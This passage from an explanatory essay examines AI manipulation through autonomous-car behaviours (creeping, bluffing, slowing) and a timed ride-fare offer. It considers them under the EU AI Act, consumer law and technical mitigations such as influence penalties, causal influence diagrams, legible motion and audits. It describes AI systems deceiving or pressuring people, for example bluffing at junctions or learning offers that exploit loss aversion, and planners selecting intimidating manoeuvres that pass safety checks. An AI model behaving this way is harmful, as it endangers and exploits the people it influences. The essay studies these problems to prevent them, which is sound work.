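| Timed fare offer | Yes | Yes | High | About $1 on average |
| Slowing a tailgater | Plausibly | Yes | High | A short delay, but less danger |

If a definition of manipulation requires harm, the slow-down doesn't qualify, whereas Susser and colleagues could call it justified manipulation. The difference matters to an engineer, who would have to justify the slow-down under their account.

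They can also disagree about the fare offer. Suppose nobody at the company chose to exploit loss aversion, and the app learned the timing by trial and error because that timing increased revenue. Susser and colleagues require an intention, and it isn't clear whose it would be. Carroll and colleagues could still find intent in how the app selects its offers, though they acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for it, including the product's purpose and the effects its designers could have foreseen.

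It is also not always clear whether influence is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. When the car bluffs, the driver sees every movement but does not know what the car will do next. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies "covert" to conversations with AI systems and requires the objective to be hidden as well. A car's objective is obvious when it creeps forward to turn, but not when it makes what may look like the same movement to test a driver's reactions, as in Sadigh's experiments.

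Whether an influence is harmful depends on the person. An autonomous car that creeps slightly helps the average oncoming driver but harms one with a lorry close behind, and the car may not be able to detect which driver it has met.

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four conditions are all met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
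2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

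Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may already find such decisions harder.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these conditions as covering manipulation that nobody intended. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data (the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this) or by exploiting human feedback. But incidental manipulation doesn't count as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The ban can also apply when people notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it, so it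 is broader than a ban on hidden influence.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors are its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it accumulates or can be reversed. An injury serious enough to affect someone's health qualifies, but bruises normally don't.

The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), such persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided it explains the system's objectives and how the system works.

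The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission approved the draft guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

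National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this system highly fragmented and decentralised. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often authorities have used their powers.

### Would the ban catch the four cases?

Creeping forward would probably fail the second condition, because it accurately shows the driver what the car is about to do. The slow-down might count as subliminal if the driver can't notice it, but it makes harm less likely.

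The bluff comes closest to being prohibited. It could count as deceptive if an authority accepts that a movement can present false information, and it makes drivers brake when they otherwise wouldn't. A single bluff is unlikely to injure anyone. But if one in 100,000 caused a serious injury, a fleet that bluffed 10,000 times a day would cause one every ten days on average. The test in the guidelines is whether harm is reasonably likely to result from using the system, which suggests looking at the whole fleet.

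The fare offer probably satisfies the second condition, since the guidelines list techniques that alter people's sense of time and make them impatient. The third condition is plausible too, but an average loss of $1 is not significant harm. Reaching a million riders wouldn't necessarily change that, because the guidelines require a material and significant effect on each individual. A commuter who took such an offer twice a day for 230 days would lose about $460 a year, which might be significant for someone in poverty.

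Article 5(1)(b) could apply if the service targeted people because they were in debt. Under the guidelines, it does not cover targeting based on broad characteristics such as someone's phone model or "how much and where they travel", which are among the things a ride service is most likely to know. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money, but the Act itself does not ban this when the sums are small.

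Article 5 may not cover the three driving cases. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from most of the Act when it is part of certain products that have their own approval laws, including motor vehicles, and Article 5 is not among the provisions that still apply. On a literal reading, the Act would then cover the pricing app, whose harm is usually too small for the ban to apply, but not the driving software that bluffs. Vehicle approval rules and ordinary traffic law would have to deal with the bluffing.

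European consumer law fits the fare offer better. The European Commission explains that an unfair commercial practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. Even accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts that decision. In a 2024 case, the Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's choices.

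American law judges the countdown offer mainly by whether it is deceptive, and it would be hard to call the countdown a lie if the fare really does rise after a minute. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who notes that most state and federal laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but that courts still treat it as key evidence. The usual test of how a reasonable person would react also works badly when an offer targets one person at one moment, and the company may not be able to reconstruct what each customer saw.

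### Penalising influence

Engineers can try to build limits into the planner itself. One way is to subtract a penalty for changing what people do, compared with what they would do under a *baseline policy*. At the left turn, the planner could maximise

*R* − *κ* × |*P*(stop | action) − *P*(stop | baseline)|,

where *R* is the car's expected reward and *κ* sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the baseline is to stay still, and the car turns only if the driver stops. Creeping raises the chance that an ordinary driver stops by 7 percentage points and the car's reward by 0.07. For a driver with a lorry behind, both figures are about three times as large. A penalty weight *κ* above 1 therefore stops the car creeping towards either driver, and a *κ* below 1 stops it in neither case. The penalty can't separate the drivers whom creeping helps from the one it endangers, because it depends on how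 much people's behaviour changes and not on whether the change is good for them. It would also discourage the car from slowing to calm a tailgater.

The choice of baseline can reverse which behavior counts as influence. If the baseline is to creep, as many human drivers do, then staying still counts as influence because it leads more drivers to go. A large penalty on influence would then make the car creep. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem with recommendation systems, where the baseline might be random posts, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Using average human driving as the baseline would also mean the car isn't penalized for copying any bad habits local drivers have.

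### Keeping the response model out of the planner

Carroll and colleagues also describe hiding the incentive from the system. Researchers can identify the incentive with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows how a system's actions affect its reward. If a path runs from the car's movement through the driver's decision to the car's reward, the car has an incentive to influence the driver. Engineers can make the planner ignore that link by having it assume that the driver will do the same thing whatever the car does.

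The car must still predict how people will react to it, so a separate safety check could use the full response model to reject dangerous plans. At the left turn, the planner itself would predict that 11.9% of drivers go whether or not the car creeps, so it would gain nothing from creeping to change their minds. The drawback is that the car would be too cautious, because its planner wouldn't predict that people will make room.

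The safety check can also reintroduce the influence. Suppose the planner relies on the check to rule out collisions and proposes the quickest plans first. A plan to creep gently and then turn fails because 4.7% of drivers would still go. A plan to lurch forward until going is worth only −6 to the driver passes because that figure falls to 0.7%. Trying plans until one passes would select the more intimidating manoeuvre. The check could instead require a plan to be safe even if the driver doesn't react, but this would make the car more cautious still.

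Carroll and colleagues warn that when engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust a system, they can push it towards manipulation even if its stated objective is short-term. A team that keeps whichever version of its software gets through junctions fastest may end up with a car that pressures people to give way, although its planner doesn't model how they react.

### Making the car's intention easy to read

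A car can make its influence less covert by moving in ways that show what it is about to do. It might turn its wheels early, or stop well short of the line when it is going to wait.

Such signals work only if cars use them honestly. Suppose that half the cars waiting at a junction are about to turn. If 80% of those roll forward first, and 10% of the others do, a driver who sees a car roll forward can be 89% sure that it will turn. If the cars that are not turning start to bluff and roll forward half the time, the driver can be only 62% sure. One company's bluffing could therefore make honest signals less useful to everyone.

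A planner that chooses the clearest movement also has to predict what people will infer from it, and it could use the same prediction to mislead them. Clear movement reveals only the next manoeuvre, not the objective behind it. It also doesn't help with the fare offer, where the company would have to explain in words why the rider is seeing that price at that moment.

### Outside audits

An auditor who reads only the planner's objective would often miss the problem. A reward for getting through junctions quickly is enough to make a planner creep or bluff, even if the objective never mentions influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to examine the whole training setup, including the data.

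A test by Kenton and colleagues changes how a system's actions affect the world and checks whether the system adapts. An auditor could run the car's software in a simulation where oncoming drivers ignore creeping. If the car stops creeping once it has adapted to these drivers, it was probably creeping to influence drivers. If it keeps creeping, it may just be trying to see round a parked van.

Simulation avoids manipulating real people, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are. Studying autonomous cars on the road is more realistic, but it requires a lot of data, and the cars' effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes how people drive. An auditor could ask passengers whether they approve of how the system has influenced them, but would struggle to find the oncoming drivers it influenced.

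The most basic obstacle to an audit is access, because companies have little reason to help outsiders find manipulation in their products. By 2023, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the trained models' weights, which Carroll and colleagues considered the most important part for an audit. If a car company likewise published its planner's objective but kept the trained network private, auditors could not run the simulation with creeping cars.
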